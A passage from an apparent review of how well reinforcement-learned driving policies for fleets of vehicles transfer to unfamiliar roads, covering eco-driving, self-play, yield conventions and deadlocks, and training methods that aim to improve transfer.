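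When every vehicle eco-drove, emissions at intersections fell by 11 to 22%, depending on the city. Eco-driving by only 10% of vehicles still achieved a quarter to a half of that reduction. About 70% of the benefit came from 20% of the intersections.

The results differ from those of *IntersectionZoo* partly because vehicles can fall back on human-like driving. Suppose a policy cuts emissions by 20% on half of all roads and raises them by 20% on the other half, with equal traffic on each. Its average benefit is zero. If vehicles use the policy only where it helps, the average benefit is 10%, even though the policy itself is no better.

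Choosing the best of fourteen candidates can also exaggerate the benefit through luck, as with Huang's champions. If none of the fourteen had a real effect and their measured benefits varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best would appear to cut emissions by about 3.4% on average. Averaging over thousands of intersections does not remove this error, because it is in the same direction at each one, but running new simulations after the choice would remove it. The team ran each scenario five times, which lowers the random variation, and a reduction of 11 to 22% is probably too large for chance to explain.

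At some intersections the benefit was small or zero. Jayawardana and colleagues give three possible reasons: the road leaves little room for eco-driving, the chosen policy would have disrupted traffic, or the policy was not good enough, which may be a failure to transfer. Short approaches and low speed limits are associated with smaller benefits, which fits the first reason, but a well-trained policy might still achieve more on those roads. Training a separate policy for each of, say, fifty randomly chosen low-benefit intersections would show how often each explanation applies.

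The study also tests a limited form of cooperation. Each controlled vehicle was rewarded based only on its own speed, stops and emissions, and traffic lights set the order of crossing, so the vehicles never had to settle that between themselves. A controlled vehicle that approaches a red light slowly also keeps the human drivers behind it from racing up and braking, which may be why a small share of controlled vehicles brings so much of the benefit.

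### Self-play on thousands of scenes

In self-play, every learning vehicle runs the current version of the same policy, so the traffic drives better as the policy improves. Self-play has produced the strongest results on unfamiliar roads, and it requires vehicles to respond to one another as well as follow the road.

In *Building Reliable Sim Driving Agents by Scaling Self-Play*, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on thousands of scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. They used GPUDrive, a simulator that runs many scenes at once, and tested the policy on 10,000 other scenes. The vehicles reached their goals 99.8% of the time, and the combined rate of collisions and departures from the road was below 0.8%.

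With a success rate this high, we can put an upper bound on the transfer loss without comparing against road-specific policies. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the loss in goals reached is at most 0.2 percentage points.

The remaining failures still matter, because each scene lasts only about nine seconds. If 0.8% of vehicles have an incident in that time, a vehicle driving continuously would have one about every 19 minutes. Also, two scenes can be recorded on the same street, so a new scene is not always a new road.

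*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training on a much larger scale, with 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. The policy learned without human driving data, yet outperformed earlier systems on three benchmarks. In the team's own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. The researchers used a few large maps, so the variety of traffic situations may have mattered as much as the number of roads.

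In both projects, each vehicle receives its own reward, not a share of the group's. Vehicles still learn to give way, because a collision lowers both vehicles' rewards. But they have little reason to accept a delay to save others time, which a fully shared reward would encourage.

Self-play's success is compatible with the failures on *IntersectionZoo* because the two kinds of test measure different things. The self-play tests measure whether a policy reaches its goal without a crash, which ordinary human-like driving nearly always does. *IntersectionZoo* measures improvement over human-like driving, which scores zero by definition, so a policy could complete every trip safely and still show no benefit.

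### Transfer between two collections of recorded roads

Training and testing on one dataset does not show whether a policy would cope with roads that someone else recorded elsewhere. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) reports a test of this for a single learning vehicle. It used 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes from the Waymo dataset, and the same numbers from nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving. All the nuPlan scenes came from Boston.

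They trained five reinforcement learning algorithms on each dataset, with and without an extra network that predicts how soon the vehicle will crash or leave the road. They then tested every policy on both datasets. Averages over the ten versions, in per cent of scenes, are:

| Trained on | Success on Waymo | Success on nuPlan | Off the road on Waymo | Off the road on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
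| Waymo | 84.7 | 68.0 | 18.3 | 11.8 |
| nuPlan | 72.1 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 18.5 |

Policies trained on Waymo lost 16.7 points on nuPlan, while policies trained on nuPlan lost only 2.6 points on Waymo. These generalisation gaps suggest that policies transfer better from nuPlan to Waymo, although Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude the opposite.

The transfer loss supports the researchers' conclusion. On nuPlan, policies trained on Waymo were 6.7 points behind policies trained on nuPlan. On Waymo, policies trained on nuPlan were 12.6 points behind policies trained on Waymo. The gap is misleading here because the nuPlan scenes were harder for these algorithms, even after training on them.

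The asymmetry is clearest in how often policies left the road. Policies trained on Waymo left nuPlan's roads less often than policies trained on nuPlan itself. On Waymo's roads, the rate of leaving the road was nearly 12 percentage points higher for policies trained on nuPlan than for those trained on Waymo.

The pattern does not hold for every algorithm. OnCRPO without the extra network succeeded in 90% of Waymo scenes after training on nuPlan, compared with 82% after training on Waymo. But its average penalty for crashing and leaving the road was almost three times as high after training on nuPlan, so it reached more destinations by driving less safely.

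Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the asymmetry to greater variety in the Waymo scenes, which have more vehicles, longer tracks and more intersections. That is plausible, but they compare only two datasets, which differ in traffic as well as roads. Training on subsets of Waymo with equally heavy traffic but different numbers of intersections would help separate the effect of roads from that of traffic.

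### A large drop on the same roads

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) shows how far a single vehicle's performance can fall even when the road stays the same. It introduces 100 pairs of routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road geometry and surrounding traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes an obstacle, its appearance or the response it requires. Where the paper mentions changes of layout, it means the arrangement of objects on the road.

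The success rates of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8%, in relative terms, on the changed routes. One of the stronger models, SimLingo, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. A hand-written expert with full access to the simulator's data fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, which shows that the changed routes were still drivable. Checking the routes with this expert takes less work than training a new policy for every road, but it does not show how well a policy with ordinary sensors could do.

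Some models had learned to react to particular objects instead of to the available space. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true position of every object, scored 100 on one type of construction site. Its score fell to zero when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the lane. Real streets differ in their signs, barriers and parked vehicles as well as their geometry, so a policy that relies on such cues can fail on a new street even if it could easily follow the road.

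## Why cooperation learned on some roads fails on others

Cooperation may transfer poorly because training on a few road layouts leaves it ambiguous which rule a driving model should learn. For example, a model that avoids traffic cones and one that avoids blocked space behave alike as long as every construction site has cones. Transfer may also fail because a vehicle's inputs change meaning on a new road, because the vehicles' convention for who goes first depends on the shape of the junction, or because one vehicle's unfamiliar action puts its neighbours in situations they never met in training. All four problems can occur at once, and in neural networks of any size, so they do not depend on Huang and Nitschke's idea that simple networks transfer badly.

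### Many policies fit a few roads

Suppose a vehicle measures its distance to the left edge of the road, x_L, and to the right edge, x_R, and steers by the formula

u = a(x_L − 22.5) − b(x_R − 22.5)

where a positive u means steering left, and a and b are learned weights. On a training road 45 m wide, the two distances always add up to 45, so the formula reduces to

u = (a + b)(x_L − 22.5)

Training can determine the sum of the weights a and b, but not how that sum is split between them, because every split keeps the vehicle in the middle of the road and earns the same score.

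On a road 40 m wide, a vehicle with b = 0 stays 22.5 m from its left edge, which is 2.5 m to the right of the middle. A vehicle with a = 0 uses its right edge instead and drives 2.5 m to the left of the middle. Two oncoming vehicles that both use the left edge pass safely, with 5 m between their centres. If one uses the left edge and the other the right edge, they meet head-on.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish between these predictors, so which one the procedure returns is arbitrary. In image recognition, medical prediction and language processing, they trained the same model several times with different random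 seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). The models had similar ordinary test scores but behaved differently when tested on data unlike the training data. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same effect in reinforcement learning agents.

Some evidence from driving also fits this explanation, including Cherry's finding that training scores did not predict performance on new intersections. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained groups of simulated vehicles to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. Each vehicle received the state of a traffic light as one of three numbers, with nothing to indicate which meant stop. After training, the researchers had to watch each policy drive to work out which number it treated as red. Vehicles from one training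 run could therefore treat a signal as green when vehicles from another treat it as red.

D'Amour and colleagues also offer a way to recognise underspecification. Identically trained models should all show the same defects if the training data conflict with what the model will need later, but their results should vary if training merely leaves the choice of policy open. On this test, the record of evolved drivers is mostly evidence against underspecification. All sixty of Huang's champions did badly on the new tracks, and none of Togelius's thirty transfers reached his standard for proficient driving. If policies that transfer were common among those that fit one track, a few of these ninety results should have been good. Either such policies are rare or underspecification was not the only problem.

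### Acting under uncertainty about the road

A model that labels images makes one guess per image, but a vehicle acts many times on the same road and can repeat a mistake. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that this changes the best policy. In its example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos, looking through the windows works better if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps.

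A vehicle may learn exactly when it can cross a training junction at full speed. Training discourages it from slowing down to look, because crossing would take longer, although slowing down would be safer at an unfamiliar junction.

Formally, the training roads D are compatible with many possible environments M. The expected test score of a policy π is its average score over those possibilities,

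E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where J_M(π) is the policy's score in environment M. The vehicle does not know which M it is in, so part of the situation is hidden from it even when its sensors work perfectly. Ordinary training maximises the score on the training roads and ignores this uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, and that the best one generally needs memory.

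A simple experiment shows why memory matters. An agent had to keep guessing the label of an image until it got it right, and lost a point for each wrong guess. The trained agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess to the end. Suppose there are two possible labels, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that remembers its guesses needs 1.1 on average. Without memory, the best strategy is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which means choosing the likelier label 75% of the time and takes 1.6 guesses on average. An agent that always picks the likelier label never finishes in one case out of ten. In the same way, a vehicle at a new junction can get stuck waiting for a signal or gap that will never come.

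In another experiment, a standard PPO agent trained on only 50 mazes. Its score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. These experiments used single agents in games, and no one seems to have tested the theory on a group of vehicles. The theory predicts that policies with memory will cope better on new roads, which would be easy to check.

Kirk and colleagues consider it almost certainly impossible to guarantee transfer from the formal definition of a family of environments alone. For example, if traffic keeps left on some roads and right on others, a vehicle trained on only one kind has no way to learn what to do on the other. Transfer always relies on some further assumption, such as that new roads only recombine familiar parts.

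### Inputs that change their meaning

A policy can also fail because the same input values represent different situations on different roads. The end-to-end policy that left the road at a highway merge may have failed for this reason, if it had learned to turn at particular map coordinates.

Distance readings have a similar problem. Suppose a vehicle drives along the middle of a bend of radius R, on a road that extends a distance w to either side. A sensor pointing straight ahead detects the outer edge of the road at

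d = √( (R + w)² − R² ) = √( 2Rw + w² )

When a vehicle in the middle of the road enters a bend, its forward distance sensor measures the distance to the road's outer edge. On a road 45 m wide with a bend of radius 200 m, this is about 97 m. On a road 7 m wide with a bend of radius 50 m, it is 19 m. A policy trained on the wide road could learn that a reading of 19 m nearly always means an obstacle, and brake hard. On the narrow road it would then brake at every bend, and the vehicle behind would have to react. Other sensors might help distinguish a bend from an obstacle, but training on the wide road did not require the policy to combine their readings.

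Xu and colleagues' comparison of input designs is the most direct multi-vehicle test of this explanation. Giving the network points along the lane boundaries instead of distances to those boundaries made cars collide with each other more often, mainly on the new layouts.

In *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation*, Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the road layout from the network's inputs altogether. They divided the next 50 m of the car's planned path into one-metre patches. For each patch where the path crosses another vehicle's, the network receives the times until that vehicle arrives, until it has left, and until the car itself arrives. Crossings at different angles are therefore represented in the same way. The network controls only whether the car accelerates, brakes or keeps its speed.

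They trained one policy on a crossing with one lane in each direction and another on a crossing with three, then tested both on thirteen scenarios, with 1,000 runs each. A run succeeded if the car got through without a collision or near-collision. The other vehicles never braked for it. The last column of the table is a hand-written rule that accelerates only if the car and each crossing vehicle would arrive more than 1.6 seconds apart. Success rates in five of the scenarios, in per cent, were:

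| Scenario | Trained on one lane | Trained on three lanes | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-lane crossing | 87.4 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Three-lane crossing | 58.0 | 83.9 | 73.0 |
| Two three-lane crossings in a row | 52.8 | 64.8 | 85.7 |
| Following other traffic | 99.2 | 91.3 | 100.0 |
| Following slower traffic | 39.3 | 97.2 | 88.5 |

The policy trained on three lanes averaged 84.2% on the twelve scenarios that were new to it, about the same as on the scenarios it was trained on. Kurzer and colleagues attribute this to the inputs, but they did not train a policy with ordinary inputs for comparison.

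The policy trained on one lane used the same inputs but transferred much less well. Its transfer loss on the three-lane crossing was 26 points, compared with 2 in the opposite direction. An input can keep its meaning on a new road but take values the policy has never dealt with, such as several occupied patches close together. Making inputs independent of the layout therefore helps only if training also covers enough of the values they can take.

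### Yielding to the right

Even vehicles that interpret their inputs correctly need a convention for who goes first, and a convention can work on one layout and fail on another. One example is the rule "yield to the vehicle on your right", when vehicles drive on the right-hand side, go straight on where they can, and reach the junction together.

At a T-junction with a vehicle on every arm, the vehicle on the through road with the side road to its left has no vehicle on its right, so it goes first. The vehicle on the side road was yielding to it and goes second. The remaining vehicle was yielding to the one on the side road and goes last. The rule produces a complete order without messages or memory.

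At a crossroads with a vehicle on every arm, each vehicle yields to the one on its right. The vehicle from the south yields to the one from the east, east yields to north, north to west, and west to south, so all four wait forever. If any arm is empty, one vehicle has nothing on its right and can go, and the others can then follow in turn.

If each arm is occupied independently with probability q, the probability of deadlock is q⁴ at the crossroads and zero at a T-junction. The angles between the arms matter as well as their number, because at a Y-junction with three arms at equal angles each driver again has someone on the right, and the probability is q³.

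| Layout | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y-junction, equal angles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 73% |
| Crossroads | 0.01% | 6% | 66% |

A policy trained only on T-junctions could follow the rule "yield to the right" without failing. Adding "but go if everyone has stopped" would earn the same score there, so training would not favour the addition. Light traffic at a crossroads hides the problem almost as well, since at q = 0.1 only one encounter in 10,000 ends in deadlock.

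On a roundabout, the same rule causes a different blockage. Where people drive on the right, traffic circulates anticlockwise, so a vehicle about to enter is on the right of those already on the ring, and they must stop for it. If there is a queue at every entrance, vehicles keep entering, and only those leaving at the first exit get out before they have to stop. Suppose four vehicles fit between one entrance and the next, and a quarter of the vehicles take the first exit. The ring is full after about five have entered from each arm. By then the vehicles stopped on the ring also block the exits, and nobody can move.

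Where people drive on the left, traffic goes clockwise around a roundabout, so circulating vehicles are on the right of those waiting to enter. Giving way to vehicles from the right therefore keeps the roundabout clear.

### Why identical vehicles get stuck

Other rules can cause the same deadlock at the crossroads. If four vehicles have the same view, the same speed and the same deterministic policy (one that always gives the same command for the same inputs), they all receive the same command, so either all four wait or all four go. Their situations remain symmetrical afterwards, so this repeats at every later moment. Memory does not help, because their memories are identical too.

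Real vehicles rarely arrive at exactly the same time, but a small difference in arrival times helps only if the policy uses it. Once all four vehicles have stopped at their lines, a policy without memory cannot determine which arrived first.

Random choice can break the tie, but the best amount of randomness depends on the layout. If each of four waiting vehicles moves off with probability 0.25, exactly one moves 42% of the time, and two or more move 26% of the time. With the same probability and six vehicles waiting at a six-arm junction, two or more move 47% of the time.

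Deadlocks of this kind occur in simulations. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), eight vehicles reach a symmetrical four-way intersection together and all stop. A hand-written procedure detects the deadlock and makes one vehicle accelerate slightly as a probe. That vehicle crosses first, and the others follow in clockwise order. In *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025), Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno treat the same difficulty as a learning problem for agents that do not communicate their intentions. The learned policy determines the side on which an agent passes each of the others, and how much weight it gives each encounter.

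The amount of traffic also affects how often vehicles get stuck. *COOR-PLT* (2022) describes a learned controller for platoons (groups of vehicles that travel together) at an intersection without signals. Deadlocks became rarer during training, but with one setting of the controller they persisted, especially in heavy traffic. The paper attributes these deadlocks to long platoons, which the controller preferred when traffic was heavy.

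There is less evidence that learned conventions fail because of a new layout. The vehicles in *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learned to give priority to the right, and were tested with up to three, four or eight arriving almost simultaneously. This is a good test of whether vehicles follow a convention, but it used the same intersections as training. Xu and colleagues' results on new layouts are mixed. Their policy, trained on an intersection, had nearly three times as many collisions between cars on a roundabout as on a new intersection, which fits the explanation. But on an on-ramp, where priority also works differently, it had no more than on the new intersection.

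### How training conditions shape a convention

Pal and colleagues did not program any road rules, so their study shows which conventions emerge under different conditions. All vehicles shared one policy and sensed their surroundings through simulated distance sensors with a 50 m range. They earned a reward for reaching their destination and lost the same amount for colliding or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for slow progress and jerky driving.

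Even at the same intersection, vehicles learned different driving conventions depending on how many trained together. When there were few, they learned to circle the middle as if it were a roundabout. When there were more, they kept to lanes on the right and obeyed the traffic lights. A vehicle that trained alone had no reason to obey the lights.

Sensor noise had a similar effect. When the simulator randomly deleted a quarter or a half of the distance readings, vehicles kept to their lanes more consistently, presumably because lanes made other vehicles easier to predict. When it deleted three quarters, they learned poorly.

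Some of the conventions were arbitrary. On a one-way highway, faster vehicles settled on the right and slower ones on the left. The opposite arrangement, which is usual where people drive on the right, would also have let fast vehicles pass.

Conventions that depend this much on training conditions could easily fail elsewhere. Circling, for example, needs open space in the middle, which a narrow crossroads may not have. Pal and colleagues found that vehicles at an intersection copied from a real one let whichever arrived first leave first about 85% of the time. But they measured this on the intersection used for training, and they report no tests on unfamiliar roads.

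In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether varied layouts prevent such narrow conventions, using simple two-player grid games. In one game, the players start on opposite sides and must move onto different green squares. Either assignment of squares works as long as the players agree. Players trained together on one fixed layout settled on an assignment, but often failed when paired with players from another training run, even on that same layout.

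Jha and colleagues then trained players with the starting positions and green squares in new places each time. These players had never seen the fixed layout, but they scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955 on it when paired with partners from other training runs. A convention such as "red goes up" doesn't help when the squares keep moving, so the players had to learn to respond to what their partner was doing.

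The result also held in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained on varied kitchens worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on a single kitchen, even those that had trained with many partners. When the agents trained on varied kitchens then trained on just one, for a thirtieth as long as before, they did better in that kitchen but worse in new ones. This suggests that narrow conventions can return quickly.

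Two methods that train agents on a single kitchen scored zero on all 100 new kitchens. These scores are weak evidence about coordination, because Jha and colleagues found that such agents learn sequences like "move to the third cell from the left and interact". An agent that cannot find the onions in a new kitchen will fail whether or not it can coordinate, as will a vehicle that cannot follow a new road.

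In tests with 80 people, the agents trained on varied kitchens collided with their human partners least often, but they scored lower than the best agents trained on the test kitchen itself. Getting out of the way seems to transfer well but reduce efficiency somewhat.

The games leave out much of what makes driving hard. They have only two players, who see the whole grid and can stop instantly. Real vehicles have limited views and need room to brake, so a rule that relies on watching what the other vehicle does may work less well at speed.

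### When one vehicle's mistake affects the others

When a vehicle is trained with copies of itself, its neighbours mostly drive well on the training road, at least late in training, so it rarely sees one stop in the middle of a junction for no reason. On a new road, a vehicle that misjudges a bend may stop like this, and its neighbours then face an unfamiliar situation even if they could have handled the bend.

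Suppose each unfamiliar action causes k more among the neighbours on average. If k is below 1, a single action leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If two neighbours are close enough to be affected, and each responds badly 30% of the time, each failure causes an average of k = 0.6 further failures, and the total is 2.5, including the first. With three neighbours, k is 0.9 and the total is 10. A layout that brings vehicles closer together can therefore cause many more failures without making any one vehicle more likely to start one.

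Driving experiments support half of this explanation, that unfamiliar behaviour by other vehicles can make a policy fail. Kurzer and colleagues' one-lane policy succeeded in 99.2% of runs when following other traffic, but in only 39.3% when that traffic was slower, on the same road. With one of the network designs that Toghi and colleagues tested, a wider range of starting conditions caused crashes in most episodes. They had designed their highway merge so that it would fail if any automated vehicle did not cooperate.

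Unfamiliar heavy traffic barely affected Yang and colleagues' lane-changing cars, which is evidence against the explanation. But that traffic hardly reacted to the cars, so one car's mistake had little chance to spread.

The other half, that a new layout makes vehicles unsettle one another, remains an inference. Measuring it requires mixing policies on the test road. Let S(p, π, c) be the score of one vehicle with policy π on road c when all its neighbours use policy p. If π is the transferred policy and π_c a road-specific one, the transfer loss divides into two parts:

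S(π_c, π_c, c) − S(π, π, c) = [ S(π_c, π_c, c) − S(π_c, π, c) ] + [ S(π_c, π, c) − S(π, π, c) ]

The first bracket is the loss from the vehicle's own driving when its neighbours are competent, and the second is the further loss when its neighbours also use the transferred policy. Suppose the three scores are 0.8 when all the vehicles are road-specific, 0.7 when one transferred vehicle drives among them, and 0.4 when all the vehicles are transferred. The vehicle's own driving then accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 loss, and its neighbours' driving accounts for the other 0.3.

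Different conventions could distort the result. A transferred vehicle that yields to the right may collide with road-specific vehicles that yield to the left, even if each rule works well within its own group. The first bracket would then be large, and the second could even be negative.

### Separating the explanations

Of the four explanations, only the one about inputs has had a direct test with several vehicles on new layouts. The others rest on single-vehicle experiments, tests on the training roads, or games. Each would need a different experiment:

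| Explanation | Experiment that would isolate it | Closest driving experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Few roads leave the choice of policy open | Train many policies identically and compare their spread on new roads | Cherry trained ten controllers per regime but tested only the best |
| Inputs change their meaning | Change one input, retrain, and compare familiar and new roads | Xu and colleagues did this, with one network per design |
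| Conventions depend on the layout | Record who goes first at the training junction, then at junctions of other shapes | Pal and colleagues measured right of way at the training junction |
| Mistakes unsettle other vehicles | Make one vehicle brake without warning on the training road | Toghi and colleagues varied the starting conditions |

The experiment on conventions would be among the easiest to run, because it requires no new training. A crossroads has only eleven combinations of two or more occupied arms. Running a trained policy on all of them, first with vehicles arriving simultaneously and then with each vehicle in turn arriving slightly early, would show whether it yields according to which side the other vehicle is on, which vehicle arrived first, or something else. Repeating the runs at a T-junction, a Y-junction and a roundabout would show where that convention stops working.

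## Training methods meant to improve transfer

If different policies can do equally well on a few training roads, engineers can train on more roads or choose the roads better. They can also change how much of the driving the policy has to learn, what inputs it receives, or how other vehicles behave during training. If these methods fail, they can retrain the policy when it reaches a new road. Researchers have tried all of these methods, but rarely with several learning vehicles on layouts outside the training set.

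### Random roads and deliberately difficult ones

The simplest method is domain randomisation of the road, in which a program generates a road with random width, curves and junctions before each episode. In PGDrive's single-car experiments, policies drove better on new maps as the number of training maps grew. The method needs only a road generator, but it can waste a lot of practice. For example, if a policy already drives 70% of the random roads well and another 20% are impossible with its sensors, only the remaining 10% give it useful practice.

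Automatic environment design is meant to raise that share. PAIRED, an algorithm from 2020, trains three networks together. A generator designs an environment, and two policies, a student and a rival, each attempt it. The generator's reward is the rival's score minus the student's. On an easy road both might score 0.9, and on an impossible one both score zero, so the reward is zero in either case. If the rival scores 0.8 at some junction and the student 0.3, the reward is 0.5, and the generator will produce similar junctions until the student catches up.

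The difference in scores estimates the student's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best possible score on that road. The transfer loss L on a road is never larger than the regret there, because no road-specific policy can beat the best possible one. A student whose worst regret is small would therefore transfer well to every road the generator can draw. But the rival may itself be far from the best possible policy, and the estimate is then too low.

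Later algorithms need less computation because they don't train a rival. Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws random environments, estimates regret from the student's own training errors, and stores the environments with the highest estimates for further practice. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored environments, which on a road could mean narrowing a lane or adding an arm to a junction.

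With several vehicles, the difficulty of a road also depends on who else is driving on it, so *MAESTRO* (2023) extends environment design to two players. Its algorithm, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* sets out step by step, keeps a population of co-players with different levels of skill, each with its own store of environments. When the generator proposes an environment, the student plays in it against these co-players. If the student's regret with one of them is high, the algorithm adds the environment to that co-player's store so that the same pairing can come up again.

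MAESTRO outperformed several strong baselines in competitive games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In cooperative driving, however, high regret can simply mean that the partner follows a different convention for who goes first. More practice with that partner would teach the student to adapt to that convention, which may not help in a fleet where every vehicle runs the student's policy.

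A homogeneous team could avoid this problem if the generator compared a whole team of students with a whole team of rivals. For example, students that had trained on T-junctions and learned to yield to the right would all get stuck at a crossroads with a vehicle on every arm. If the rivals had learned a way to break the tie, the generator would earn a large reward for proposing that crossroads, and the students would have to learn one too. This would target coordination directly, but it would require training a second team and a generator.

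### Choosing training roads by distance

Cho and colleagues choose training tasks using an explicit estimate of how performance falls with distance. Their method, model-based transfer learning, trains a separate policy on each chosen task. On every other task, it uses whichever of these policies does best there. The estimated score of a policy trained on task x and used on task x′ is

Ĵ(π_x, x′) = J(π_x, x) − θ · |x − x′|

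where x and x′ are values of one property, such as road length, and θ is the loss in score per unit of difference.

Suppose the tasks are six roads from 100 to 600 m long, and θ is 0.1 per 100 m. A policy trained at 200 m scores 0.80 there. If a second policy would also score 0.80 on its own road, the best place to train it is 500 m:

| Road length (m) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
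| Policy trained at 200 m | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Policy trained at 500 m | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Better of the two | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The average rises from 0.62 to 0.73. Training the second policy at 400 or 600 m would give 0.72.

Cho and colleagues predict how well a policy will do on its own training task before they train it. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at an untried value from the scores already measured and gives a margin of uncertainty. To choose the next training task, they add a multiple of the margin to the prediction, which favours tasks in unexplored parts of the range. After training the new policy, they test it on all the tasks, update the estimates and choose again.

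They tried this on ten traffic problems, each with 40 or 50 variants. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Training | Policies trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all variants | 1 | 0.606 |
| A separate policy for each variant | 40 or 50 | 0.678 |
| Training variants chosen at random | 15 | 0.759 |
| Training variants chosen by the model | 15 | 0.767 |

Nearly all of the improvement over separate training came from having fifteen policies and using the best one for each variant. Choosing the training variants with the model instead of at random added less than 0.01. This procedure requires fifteen training runs, plus a test of every policy on every variant. The result describes the whole procedure, not the transfer of any one policy, as was also the case when Jayawardana and colleagues picked among fourteen candidates for each city intersection.

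Only one of the ten problems varied the road layout, by changing the length of the road, and its learned policy controlled traffic lights. The eco-driving problems involved fleets of vehicles, but they varied only the share of controlled vehicles, the amount of traffic or the length of the green phase. The method has therefore not yet been tested on whether road-following or coordination transfers across layouts.

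The formula would be difficult to extend to layouts because it handles only one property at a time, and there is no obvious way to put a T-junction and a roundabout on the same numerical scale. It also predicts the same drop in both directions between two tasks. This does not fit the results of Kurzer and colleagues, where success fell sharply from a one-lane crossing to a three-lane one but not in the opposite direction.

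### A learned correction to a conventional controller

Another approach is to leave part of the driving to a controller that already works on many roads. Jayawardana, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Cooperative Eco-driving via Multi-residual Task Learning*, add a learned correction to a conventional eco-driving controller. The vehicle's acceleration is the sum of the two:

π(s, c) = π_n(s, c) + f(s, c)

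where π_n is the conventional controller, f the learned network, s the current situation and c the description of the road.

The conventional controller divides the distance to the traffic light by the current speed to find when the vehicle will arrive. If the light will be green then, the vehicle keeps its speed. If it would arrive too early, it slows to the speed that brings it to the light just as it turns green. Otherwise it drives like a human. For example, a vehicle 200 m away at 12.5 m/s would arrive in 16 seconds. If the light turns green in 20 seconds, the controller sets a target speed of 200/20 = 10 m/s.

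This part carries over to new roads because distance, speed and time are related in the same way on all of them. On a 300 m approach, the same vehicle would arrive in 24 seconds, after the light had changed, so the controller would not change the vehicle's speed. A network trained from scratch has to learn this arithmetic from examples, and may learn it only for the road lengths in its training set.

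However, the controller ignores other vehicles. If there is a queue at the light, a vehicle that arrives exactly as the light turns green will meet cars that have barely started to move. The learned correction is meant to handle cases like this. Its output is zero at the start of training, so the combined policy initially matches the conventional controller, and PPO adjusts it from there.

Jayawardana and colleagues generated nearly 600 approaches to intersections, 75 to 400 m long and with one to three lanes. The table gives the change in each measure compared with human-like driving, in per cent:

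| Policy | Emissions, 20% controlled | Throughput, 20% controlled | Emissions, 100% controlled | Throughput, 100% controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from scratch | +64.1 | −34.7 | +95.9 | −68.1 |
| Conventional controller | +13.1 | −30.1 | −25.1 | −3.9 |
| Conventional plus correction | −14.0 | +8.0 | −29.1 | +5.7 |

When every vehicle was controlled, the conventional part achieved most of the reduction in emissions by itself. When only 20% were controlled, it increased emissions, and the correction was essential. Calculating correctly on every road is therefore not enough when human drivers respond to the controlled vehicles in ways the controller does not account for.

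Random errors in the acceleration commands also reduced the combined policy's performance by only 3%, compared with 18% for the conventional controller, though these errors represent a change in the vehicle rather than the road.

Jayawardana and colleagues describe no separate set of test approaches, so their result does not measure zero-shot transfer. It is good evidence, though, that this structure makes it possible to learn one policy for hundreds of roads, which training from scratch failed to do. Several vehicles learned together, each rewarded for its own speed and emissions. The simulator changed lanes for them and traffic lights set the order of crossing, so the policy could hardly fail at road-following, and coordination was limited to adjusting speed in traffic.

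A single conventional controller may suit some roads badly. Jayawardana, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems*, therefore use several, with a second network that decides how much weight each one gets:

π(s, c) = Σₖ gₖ(s, c) · π_k(s) + f(s, c)

Here π_k is the k-th conventional controller and gₖ is its weight. One of the controllers can be set to always output zero, so that the learned part alone determines the output where none of the others helps. In simulations of Atlanta, Dallas–Fort Worth and Salt Lake City, this method reduced emissions by a further 4 to 9% compared with the strongest alternative in each setting.

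Jayawardana and colleagues trained a new policy for each of the three cities, so the experiment did not test whether a policy trained in one city works in another. They distinguish policy generalisation, in which one trained policy works on many roads, from algorithmic generalisation, in which the same training method succeeds again somewhere else. Algorithmic generalisation may be enough for a city that can afford its own training run, but a vehicle that drives from one city to another needs policy generalisation unless it changes policy on the way.

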